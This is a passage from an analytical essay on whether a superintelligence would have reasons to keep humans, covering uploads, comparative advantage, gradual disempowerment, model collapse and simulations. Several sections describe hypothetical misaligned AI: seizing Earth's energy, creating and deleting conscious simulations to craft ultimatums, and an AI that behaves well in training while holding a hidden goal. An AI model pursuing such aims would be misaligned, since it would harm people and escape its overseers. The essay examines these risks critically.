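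Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives even in simple cases. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies.

It is harder to say what happens to individuals when minds merge. Sotala and Valpola call the mind that results from merging Albert and Bob "Albob". Albob remembers both men's lives and may well feel that he is both of them. Some theories of psychological continuity imply that he is right, but this creates a logical problem. If Albert is the same person as Albob, and so is Bob, then Albert and Bob must have been the same person all along. Other theories therefore treat Albob as a new person and hold that Albert and Bob no longer exist.

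Parfit's approach makes this less alarming because, on his view, what matters is how much of Albert's psychology continues, not whether Albert is Albob. A great deal of it might continue in a merger of two people. If eight billion people merged on equal terms, the resulting mind might remember every detail of Albert's childhood, but his wishes would have only an eight-billionth of the influence on what it did. A superintelligence would have little reason to give him even that much influence, so merging with it might preserve little more of Albert than a thorough diary would.

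The philosopher Susan Schneider (2019), in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, objects to the idea that a person is simply a pattern of information. Her main example comes from a novel by Robert Sawyer, whose hero, Jake Sullivan, has an inoperable brain tumour. He pays a company to copy his mind into an android and expects to wake up in the new body, but he finds himself still in the scanner and dying. The android has the same pattern as Jake, but they cannot both be Jake, so having the same pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person. Schneider suggests that a person may also have to follow a continuous path through space and time, which would make the android a replacement for Jake.

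Schneider's objection applies to any upload made by scanning, and to every copy in a superorganism. It is less effective against an exocortex, which would gradually take over from a living brain and leave no duplicate. But she also warns that someone whose mind changes too much may become a different person, and joining a vast collective would change a mind more than almost any other enhancement. Parfit's followers could reply that identity doesn't matter, but they would still have to show that enough of the person's psychology would continue to have any influence. People who disagree about whether Jake survives his scan could therefore agree that very little of him would survive a merger with all of humanity.

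A person connected to others only as a networked mind would have better prospects. Sebo argues that closely connected minds still have a duty to respect one another's autonomy if they keep some separate beliefs and values. Many philosophers think such duties disappear once the connection is close enough. Either way, a superintelligence would respect an upload's autonomy only if it cared about such duties or had some other reason to.

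### Variety as a reason to keep individuals

The best argument for keeping members distinct is that different minds make different mistakes. *Great minds think different*, an article on gene editing, cites a well-known 2004 result by Lu Hong and Scott Page to support the view that a varied group often solves complex problems better than the same number of very bright people who think alike.

In Hong and Page's theorem, team members take turns improving a solution, each working until he gets stuck. The theorem assumes that nobody finds the best solution from every starting point, but that whenever one person gets stuck short of it, somebody else in the population can make progress. A large enough population contains many people who think exactly alike, so a team of the best individual performers consists of people who think exactly like the single best one and get stuck in the same places.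 A large enough team chosen at random almost certainly includes, for each sticking point, somebody who can make progress, so it reaches the best solution.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues against using this result as evidence for diversity. It attributes much of the effect to assumptions that have little to do with diversity or ability, such as the presence of clones, and gives counterexamples in which the result fails without those assumptions. It then changes the assumptions, intending to make the comparison fairer, and derives the opposite result, that ability trumps diversity.

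Neither theorem settles whether a superintelligence would need people. Hong and Page assume that somebody can always help when the best solver gets stuck, but we don't know whether a human could help a superintelligence. Their reasoning is more of a problem for Shulman's copies, which really are clones. A superintelligence that used such copies would have a reason to add different minds, though these needn't be human.

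Earlier research suggests that the value of diversity depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. Estimation is therefore the more promising job for human minds, because even poor guesses can cancel out. If *n* people each have an average squared error of *v*, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the average squared error of their combined estimate is

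*v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Suppose a typical person's squared error is 10,000 times a superintelligence's. If people's errors are independent, *r* is zero, and the average of a million guesses has only a hundredth of the superintelligence's squared error, so it would be foolish not to ask them. But if *r* is as little as 0.1, the average's squared error never falls below 1,000 times the superintelligence's, however many people it asks, and their opinion is almost worthless to it. People have similar brains and learn from many of the same sources, so their errors are bound to be somewhat correlated.

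### Whether AI could supply the variety

A superintelligence might have more use for people if its own components all thought alike. Current AI systems seem rather similar to one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to score how close pairs of answers were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. For the 25 models they report in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Similarity between answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

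In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request will be similar because they share a topic and usually a format. They found that even answers expressing different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but there is less of it than it appeared from the original figures.

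Jiang and colleagues also didn't measure how varied human answers would be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, about 80 per cent of answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, but people have been making that comparison since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

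In a comparison of reviewers of *Nature* papers, two AI reviewers repeated each other about six times as often as two human reviewers did. So, for now, people may well add some variety that AI lacks.

The usual reply is that a superintelligence could create more variety than humanity offers. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) regards the differences between human minds as trivial compared with the whole range of possible minds. To show that this range is infinite, he imagines a mind with a favourite number, then an otherwise identical mind whose favourite number is one higher, and so on for ever. But a committee of these minds would be no better than one adviser, so a host would need minds that differed in useful ways, not just a large number of them.

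Useful variety is harder to produce. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. This more than tripled one mathematical measure of the answers' variety, but the effective number of different ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this could have been chance. Rewording a request is about the weakest method available, though. A superintelligence could train minds on different data, give them different designs, let them develop separately for years, and draw on everything people have written. Human minds would be worth keeping for their variety only if all of these methods worked less well or took more resources.

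Even then, it wouldn't need many people. If *r* is 0.1 in the formula above, the squared error of a hundred people's combined estimate is only 9 per cent higher than that of everyone alive. A host that wanted different skills or experiences might keep more, but each new person would tend to add less than the one before.

### Humans and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in a 2025 article that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. They compare this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cells of animals and plants. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) explains that growing dependence would drive the change. As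 AI shaped more of people's thinking and behaviour, natural selection might begin to act on the combination of human and AI instead of on each separately.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out three ways this might begin. A permanent AI system that doesn't reproduce could change which human groups do well. AI systems that do reproduce could form partnerships with people. Or parents could pass AI on to their children as part of how the children develop. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) had already suggested a simple way for parents to do this, which is to copy the algorithms from their devices to the child's.

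To count as a new individual, the combination would have to reproduce as a unit and pass on its characteristics. Rainey thinks the partnership and the inherited AI could meet this condition, but the permanent system could not. The permanent system is the one most like a superintelligence, so a single superintelligence that ran everything would shape human evolution without becoming part of a new individual with us.

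Becoming part of such an individual might also be less attractive than it sounds. Many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy", according to a press release on the 2025 article from the German science news service idw. The descendants of one of the two microbes survive in our cells as mitochondria. They supply most of the cell's energy but have lost most of their genes and cannot live on their own.

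People might at least keep their own minds. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) points out that an evolutionary individual need not have a single mind. To share a mind in his strongest sense, a human and an AI would have to maintain memories of events together, use them in many kinds of thinking and revise them over time. He finds no evidence that any human and AI have done this yet. The kind of combination Rainey describes could therefore leave people mentally separate, like family members who rely on one another.

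Rainey and Hochberg's comparison also depends on each partner needing the other. Most complex cells would run out of energy without their mitochondria. An AI that relied on people to repair its machines or do part of its research would have a similar reason to keep them, but a superintelligence that could do all of this itself would not.

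## Human labour when machines can do everything better

A superintelligence that could do every job itself might still leave some to people, because its time and hardware would be limited and using them for one job would leave less for others. This is the most serious challenge to the premise that a superintelligence would always do better by replacing people, because it applies even if people are worse at everything.

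### The case for leaving work to people

The economist Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He describes a venture capitalist called Marc who types faster than his secretary but still employs him, because typing would take time away from making deals, which earns Marc far more. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning that he gives up less by doing it than Marc would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even if they are bad at it.

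Computing power is limited for an AI, as time is for Marc. Smith imagines that a certain amount of it could provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, or $2,000 worth of engineering. A human doctor provides $200 worth of care in an hour. If she sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, together they produce $2,200 worth, more than if the AI saw the patient and she did something less valuable.

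Technologists often tell Smith that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. He replies that a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so using it for anything else would mean giving up more and more. Someone who had become extremely rich might not mind paying a human doctor $2,000 for an appointment.

But Smith describes an economy that people own, where much of the demand comes from human customers. A superintelligence with its own goals wouldn't need a doctor or a haircut. It would employ people only if their work freed enough of its time.

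### What an hour of human work is worth

Suppose that an AI and a person can each produce mathematical proofs or write letters, at these invented rates:

| Worker | Proofs in an hour | Letters in an hour | Proofs given up for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Person | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The AI is 10,000 times better at proofs and 1,000 times better at letters. The person should write the letters, because she gives up only a hundredth of a proof for each one, while the AI would give up a tenth.

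If the AI works ten hours a day and needs 1,000 letters, it can write them in one hour and spend the other nine producing 900 proofs. If a hundred people each spend ten hours writing the letters instead, the AI can produce 1,000 proofs. Their 1,000 hours of work gain the AI 100 proofs, or a tenth of a proof per hour.

An hour of human work saves the AI only a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds, so the AI would never pay more than a tenth of a proof for it. The person could produce a hundredth of a proof by herself in an hour, so she gains from any wage above that. Both sides benefit if the wage is between these two figures, but even a tenth of a proof per hour might not be enough to live on.

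Further progress could raise or lower this limit. If the AI became ten times better at proofs, the 3.6 seconds that an hour of a person's work saves it would be enough for a whole proof. If it became ten times better at letters instead, an hour of her work would save it only 0.36 seconds, enough for a hundredth of a proof, and she would do no better than working alone. Smith's reply to the technologists is about AI becoming more valuable in its best uses, but people's wages also depend on how quickly AI improves at the jobs that people still do.

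### Where the argument stops

A person's work might be worth less than her upkeep. Suppose energy were the only scarce resource and she worked eight hours a day. Each day, her body would use about 2,400 watt-hours and her letters would save the AI 29 seconds. She would be worth feeding only if the AI drew more than 300 kilowatts, about as much as 430 of the chips in Colossus. Otherwise, the AI could use the energy in her food to write more letters than she did. Counting the sunlight and land needed to grow the food would make the comparison much less favourable to her.

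The AI's owner, or the AI itself, could also build more AI. In the example, one more AI would do the work of a thousand letter-writers, so an hour of human work would be worth at most a thousandth of the price of another hour of AI work. A person could earn up to $5 an hour if an hour of AI work cost $5,000, but only up to half a cent if it cost $5.

Smith acknowledges that his argument needs some limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. He thinks computing power might be such a limit, because making chips takes much more than energy. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But if producing more computing power took only more energy, he accepts that AI's owners might profit by taking the energy that people need to live. When he republished the essay two years later, he suggested that laws might have to stop data centres from using too much land and energy.

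Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a standard economic model in which output depends on technology (*A*), labour (*L*), capital such as machines and buildings (*K*), and a fixed supply of land. Wages are then proportional to

*A* × *K*ᵇ / *L*¹⁻ᵃ

where *a* and *b* measure how much labour and capital contribute. Their sum is less than 1 because land contributes the rest.

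If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, a thousandfold increase in the workforce from AI systems lowers wages by 94 per cent when the number of machines and buildings stays the same. If this capital also increases a thousandfold, wages still fall by half, because the amount of land is fixed.

Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He doubts that it can improve forever, because productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In a purely human economy, wages below subsistence would eventually starve enough workers to make labour scarce again, but with AI workers, wages could keep falling until they barely covered the cost of an AI's energy. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two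 in three by 2125. These are guesses, but he is right in his main point that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, points out that dealing with people also takes time, and that an AI could often finish a job before it had explained to a person what it wanted. The AI in the example writes a letter in 3.6 seconds, so a person's help would save time only if the AI could explain and check the letter faster than that. If one letter in a hundred contained a mistake that took the AI ten minutes to fix, corrections would take an average of six seconds a letter, and the AI would be better off without human help even if people worked for nothing. The reply adds that most jobs use something valuable besides labour. Few people would trust a human with a delivery van, for example, if an AI drove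 much more safely.

Finally, the AI might gain more by taking what people have than by trading with them. The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone, not with taking the other side's resources. The sunlight that reaches the Earth amounts to about 20 megawatts per person. If an AI captured a tenth of that and needed 300 kilowatts for each copy of itself, one person's share would power almost seven copies, which could write letters as fast as nearly 7,000 people. The AI would have to seize the planet only once to keep receiving this power.

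A superintelligent AI might not bother to seize the resources people use on Earth if it could easily collect sunlight in space, where there is two billion times as much as reaches Earth. People might also be able to make seizing those resources difficult.

Ants can't understand an offer, which weakens the pessimists' common remark that people don't trade with them. If mosquitoes could understand one, we might gladly give them cattle blood in return for not biting us. A superintelligence could explain its terms to people, so communication would be less of an obstacle, but the superintelligence would still need a reason to prefer the trade.

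### The fall in the number of horses

The world has about 40 per cent fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90 per cent fewer. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles appeared, but they still lost their jobs. Smith explains that their food had become cheaper, but they also needed stables on city land and people to look after them. Once vehicles could do the pulling, the land and the people's time were worth more elsewhere.

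Many of the horses left in rich countries are kept because people enjoy riding or racing them, so their value no longer depends on competing with lorries. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, and Smith expects governments to protect them in a way that nobody protected horses.

### Uploads compete for the same hardware

Smith's argument relies on the fact that living people don't use computing power. Uploads do, so they lose even this protection.

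Suppose a superintelligence has a fixed amount of computing power, which it can use to run either uploaded human minds or its own programs. If its programs produce more per unit of computation in every job, it can replace any upload with a program that does the same job on the same hardware, and get more of the same work without giving up anything else. Any plan that uses uploads can therefore be improved by replacing them with programs.

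An upload earns its place only if, in at least one job,

upload's output / upload's computation ≥ program's output / program's computation

Although a living worker can be worth employing despite being worse at every task, an upload must at least match the alternative's output per unit of computing power on some task to be worth running.

Suppose the AI in the example uses 10¹⁸ operations a second to write 1,000 letters an hour. It would then need 10¹⁵ operations a second to match a person's one letter an hour. An upload could match the person with that much computation only at Sandberg and Bostrom's least detailed level of emulation, which tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons and probably wouldn't preserve a particular person. An emulation that tracked each neuron's firing would need 10¹⁸ operations a second to write one letter an hour, and the AI could use the same computation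 to write 1,000.

The AI's speed is made up, but the upload's competitive position doesn't depend much on it. The program that needs the least computation for a job never needs more than an upload does, so an upload can at best tie. It could still be worth running for a rare job that no better program could do yet, or on hardware that would otherwise sit idle. It might also be useful on chips that could only emulate brains, but a superintelligence would need some other reason to build those chips.

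*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a world in which uploads are the cheapest workers available. An uploaded contract lawyer might agree to be copied if she expected the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could borrow money for its hardware and repay it from its wages. Even a few lawyers who reasoned this way would keep making copies until the wage fell nearly to the lowest that any of them would accept. Hanson later told Gizmodo that an upload's wage would fall to the cost of renting and running its hardware, plus its share of training costs and whatever extra it took to get two productive uploads to compete for each type of job.

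Hanson's uploads can pay for their hardware because their competitors are other uploads, which need just as much of it. If a program could do the lawyer's job with a thousandth of the computation, competition would push the price of her work down to about a thousandth of her hardware rent, and she could not afford to run even if she gave up every luxury. Hanson acknowledged that the upload era would end if human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost.

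### Pay and the price of computation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a model of a whole economy in which the same limit on wages appears. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that machines can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. In his model, the economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, but it can grow without more "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality.

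Restrepo concludes that, despite comparative advantage, machines would eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people might work alongside them. If only people did an essential job, its output would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and using machines for it as well would become more and more worthwhile. People might do some supplementary work alone, if it was worth less than the computing power it would take to replace them.

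In the long run,

wage ≤ value of a unit of computation × units needed to replace the worker

The computing power needed to replace a worker is the amount required for the most computationally demanding job she can do. If she does only mental work, this can't exceed what her own upload would need, assuming the upload worked as well as she did. A program that needed less computing power would lower her wage further.

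How suddenly wages reach this limit depends on what is holding automation back. Restrepo expects machines to take over jobs gradually if programs exist but computing power is scarce. If computing power is plentiful but programs are missing, each new program could abruptly lower the wages of the people whose work it does. A superintelligence could presumably write the missing programs itself, which makes sudden falls in wages more likely.

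The share of total income paid as wages would also approach zero. Carlsmith estimates that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, so matching eight billion people would take 8 × 10²⁴. Restrepo cites an estimate that the economy's computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Wages would then make up less than one part in 10²⁹ of all income.

He argues that if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources, total wages would be at least as high as in a world without AI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone of their own and produce what they did before. He admits that this reasoning fails if the zone has to compete with AI for other scarce resources, and Barnett expects such competition for land and energy.

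In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that workers would necessarily benefit. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add to output, but the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay them less. Thompson and colleagues also think automation could be slow. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if automation became 50 per cent cheaper every year. This estimate is reassuring for today's workers, but it is weak evidence about a superintelligence that could redesign the machines itself.

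They also doubt that computing power could replace athletes, because people watch sport partly for the human struggle. That would protect footballers' jobs as long as their fans had money, but an AI with no interest in football wouldn't pay to watch.

Having a body may protect human workers for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that workers' share of income could stay above zero, even with unlimited growth in computing power, if automating physical work remained expensive enough. This protection may not last, since a superintelligence would have good reason to make robots cheaper. Uploads wouldn't benefit in any case, because they would also need robots to do physical work.

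### Institutions that no longer need people

Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of humanity stopped working today. In the future he describes, the economy would no longer need their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this would remove one of the main reasons institutions serve people.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by being needed. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A company has to offer something to its workers and customers, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent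 its citizens.

Governments have committed terrible crimes even while they needed people. But that need gave people some influence even over cruel governments, which eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove this limit on governments.

People could lose influence even if AI systems never plot against humanity or suddenly become much more capable. Companies that insist on human oversight might lose business to companies that let AI decide faster. The winners could then use their profits to lobby against laws that protected workers, and people's loss of influence in one area would speed up the loss in others.

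People might remain comfortable for a long time, living on investments or a basic income while AI systems made more and more economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich countries to neglect their people because the government's income comes from oil instead of the people's work. AI could give its controllers a similar source of income. The curse isn't inevitable. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it was already a well-established democracy when it found it.

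*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair objection to the scenarios as forecasts, but it matters less to what would happen once a superintelligence existed, because the progress would already have happened.

### Law, ownership and votes

People's rights don't have to depend on their productivity. Most pensioners no longer work, but they can vote, own property and go to court. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation could make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because people also receive income from investments. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in saying this, but their argument holds for anyone who owns enough.

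A very small share of a huge economy could make everyone rich. If humanity owned a millionth of the Sun's energy output, each of eight billion people would have about 48 gigawatts, roughly 20 million times what the average person uses now. The economist Bryan Caplan draws the same distinction between wages and wealth on Econlib and reports that he and Hanson largely agreed about it. They expected wages to fall to a machine's subsistence level while people kept consuming far more than they needed to survive.

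People who own nothing would need help. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Hanson proposed taxing uploads and their copies instead of banning them, and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose out.

The comparison with pensioners is imperfect, however, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and the police and soldiers who enforce the law are human too. Nobody has seen how well rights are protected in a society that doesn't need human workers, police or soldiers, so neither side has a close precedent.

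Hanson argues that property could survive even if some groups became much stronger than others. Short people don't band together to kill tall people and take their belongings, partly because they have tall friends and partly because those who are blond might be the next victims. He therefore recommends letting uploads live, work and trade under the same laws as everyone else. This reasoning might restrain many AI systems of similar strength, since each would have something to lose if property became unsafe, but a superintelligence without rivals wouldn't need to worry about being the next victim.

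Hanson notes that voting would also need new rules if uploads could vote. Under the present rules, an upload that made a million copies of itself before an election could outvote a city.

Smith also relies on governments to stop AI from taking the energy that people need. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that this is a different argument from his original one, because people would then owe their survival to politics and not to the value of their work. Laws would protect people from a superintelligence only if governments could still enforce them or the superintelligence chose to obey them.

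## Human minds as information, test subjects and bargaining goods

A superintelligence that needed no workers could still want people for what they know, what it could learn by studying them, or what others would trade for them. People could be valuable in these ways without being good at anything, so the arguments about wages don't rule this out.

These uses differ in how much of a person they require. Some need an active mind, either living or uploaded. Others need only a stored scan, a few people as samples, or statistics about people in general. The uses also differ in how long they last, and an AI that wanted people only for a particular use would have no reason to keep them once it had finished.

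### Knowledge that only one person has

Other people also know most of what any one person knows, and much of it is written down, so a superintelligence could learn it without studying anyone's brain. The rest includes private memories and skills that nobody has put into words. The AI might copy these from a brain scan, and reading the same memory again would add nothing unless it had missed something.

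A scan of someone's mind would give the AI more information than a list of their memories, because the AI could run the scan and ask it new questions. For example, a woman who had never wondered whether her grandfather would have liked jazz might be able to work it out from what she knew of him. But the AI would need to run her for only a few minutes, and could then store the scan until it had another question.

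People who go on living will have experiences and opinions that no scan made today contains. An AI that needed to know what people currently think would therefore have a reason to keep them alive. But it would mostly need to know this because people could affect its plans, so it would make little sense to keep a population alive only to find out what its members thought.

Even an AI that did want people's current opinions could ask a sample. If a share *p* of people hold an opinion and the AI asks *n* of them at random, the typical error in its estimate is

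√(*p* × (1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a population is evenly divided on a question, an estimate from a random sample of 10,000 people has a standard error of half a percentage point. The error is almost the same whether the population is one million or eight billion.

### Whether AI needs fresh human data

People who think AI will always need humans often point to its need for fresh human data. Their main evidence is model collapse, in which generative models get worse as each new one trains on more of the earlier ones' output. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) explains that models trained this way gradually lose information about the real data.

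*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a simple mathematical case. A program fits a bell curve to some real measurements, draws new numbers from the curve, fits a second curve to those numbers, and carries on in the same way. The curve gets narrower and narrower until it has shrunk to a single point. A limited sample tends to miss the rarest values, and the next curve has no way to recover them. With a standard method of fitting, the average variance, which measures the width of the curve, after *g* rounds of *n* numbers each is

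starting variance × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵍ

If *n* is 100, about 37 per cent of the variance remains after 100 rounds, and less than 1 per cent after 500. A similar loss in a language model would tend to remove unusual phrases and opinions first.

The program in this example discards its old data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when the original data stayed in the training set and synthetic data from earlier models accumulated beside it.

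Later research is less reassuring. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* reports that accumulating too much synthetic data can still produce a worse model than training on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites researchers who think accumulation only delays collapse and each round may need new real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that regularly adding new real data prevents collapse.

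Some of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* distinguishes errors that grow without limit from related problems, such as output that narrows to a few types or exaggerates the quirks of earlier models. Keeping the old data could solve the first problem without solving the others.

Researchers had not settled the matter by August 2026, when *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) appeared. The review holds that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. It also cites a proof that a model's stability depends on keeping a high enough share of real data. The supply of unused training data is shrinking, and AI produces a growing share of what appears online.

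However, "real" data in this research means data from whatever the model is supposed to describe. A model of human writing needs text written by people, but a weather model needs measurements of the weather, which instruments such as thermometers can supply. A superintelligence that learned about people only from its own imitations of them might misunderstand them badly, though it could still learn physics from experiments.

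AI systems can also learn by trying things and finding out whether they worked, as in OpenAI's training by trial and reward. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so the result adds information even if an AI wrote the program. This works less well for jokes or legal strategies, because it is harder to tell whether an attempt succeeded. People may remain important judges of such things for some time, but a superintelligence would need their judgement only if it cared what people found funny or persuasive.

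The research on accumulation gives an AI a good reason to preserve what people have already written, and perhaps to keep collecting new material while it still has to deal with people. An archive would go out of date as people's language and tastes changed, but not if there were no people left.

### Simulations that might be people

A superintelligence would have a strong reason to predict people's behaviour as long as they could switch it off, attack it or build a rival. Statistics would often be enough, just as a supermarket can forecast bread sales without knowing anything about individual customers. But if an AI's plans depended on how a particular president would respond to an ultimatum, it might want a detailed model of her, and a scan of her brain would help.

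The AI could then run the model a million times with a different wording of the ultimatum each time, keep the wording that worked best and delete everything else. If the model were detailed enough to be conscious, the AI would have created a million people, frightened them and killed them.

Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's discussion of his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that simulates human beings to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. The AI might do this without cruelty, treating the simulations as calculations and deleting them once it had the answer.

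A simulation of a person could be conscious even if it were inaccurate. A model of Julius Caesar might get his character completely wrong and still be a conscious man who believed he was Caesar. This assumes that a computer program can be conscious, as Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would be.

The number of people alive does not limit how many the AI might simulate. If simulating a mind takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, today's chips could run about 560 billion billion minds on the Sun's entire power output. A hundred-thousandth of that output would be enough to simulate 700,000 people for every person now alive.

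A superintelligence might not need such detailed models. It could reason about a range of possible reactions without simulating any one person from beginning to end, just as an engineer can calculate the load on a bridge without tracking every atom. This would usually take less computing power, but the simpler models might still be people, because nobody knows how much detail a mind needs to be conscious.

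Yudkowsky has proposed a test that would label a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test may be overcautious, but it must never clear a program that is a person. A test that always returned "don't know" would be easy to write, but it would rule out every useful model of human behaviour. A good test is much harder to devise. Asking a superintelligence for help might make matters worse, because it could run conscious models while working on the answer.

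Commenters in *Superintelligence 12* disagree about how serious mind crime would be. One points out that it wouldn't stop living people from going about their lives. Another would accept a period of it if the AI eventually matured and stopped, because the later benefits would be so much greater. That argument is hard to assess without knowing how many simulated people would suffer first, and a fast system could create a great many within hours.

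If the AI became powerful enough that nobody could interfere with its plans, it would have much less reason to predict human behaviour. It might still want to know how other evolved species were likely to behave in case it met one. Humanity is the only technological species we know of, so its history would be valuable evidence, but additional people would soon stop adding much. If the AI studied *n* individuals from each of *s* species to estimate some trait of evolved minds in general, its average squared error would be

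*B*/*s* + *W*/(*s* × *n*)

where *B* is the variance between species and *W* the variance within them. With one species, the error can't fall below *B*, even if the AI studies everyone who has ever lived. It would learn more from simulating how other intelligent species might evolve, which could create a new set of victims.

### Keeping humanity because it is interesting

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said he wanted to build an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He expected such an AI to favour humanity and want to keep people around because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and added that Earth was vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

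The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this seldom benefits the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or study both by letting half of humanity flourish and making the other half suffer as a control group. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

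Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI might dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and then run simulations. It could simulate simplified people if that took less computing power, much as the game *SimCity* represents its citizens as little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a superintelligence with maximal curiosity would scan everyone, destroy their bodies, run many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones, and then lose interest. After that, it might take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

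Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. This seems right if the AI wants truths in general. But an AI that specifically wanted to know what humanity would do next could learn it directly only by letting humanity continue.

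Musk's argument has some merit. A curious AI that destroyed humanity before studying it properly would lose evidence it could never recover, so it would have good reason to wait. A living society also produces events that no scan contains. But the AI could get more variety by running many simulated societies, which need not be pleasant to live in. If it had enough computing power, it could run them quickly instead of waiting decades to see how they turned out.

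Alexander points out another problem with building such an AI. Developers train AI by rewarding some behaviour and punishing the rest, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that explored ruined cities and icy moons might seem curious in the way Musk hoped, but its real goal could be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be much easier if the solar system were empty.

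An AI might also have a taste for complexity. In information theory, a random string of a million digits is about as complex as a string of that length can be, because no shorter description will reproduce it. English text has patterns that make it compressible. Alexander suggests that an AI with this taste might behave well in training and later replace people with random noise. He admits that the example is exaggerated, but it shows that whether an AI keeps people could depend on what it finds interesting.

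### Selling people to somebody else

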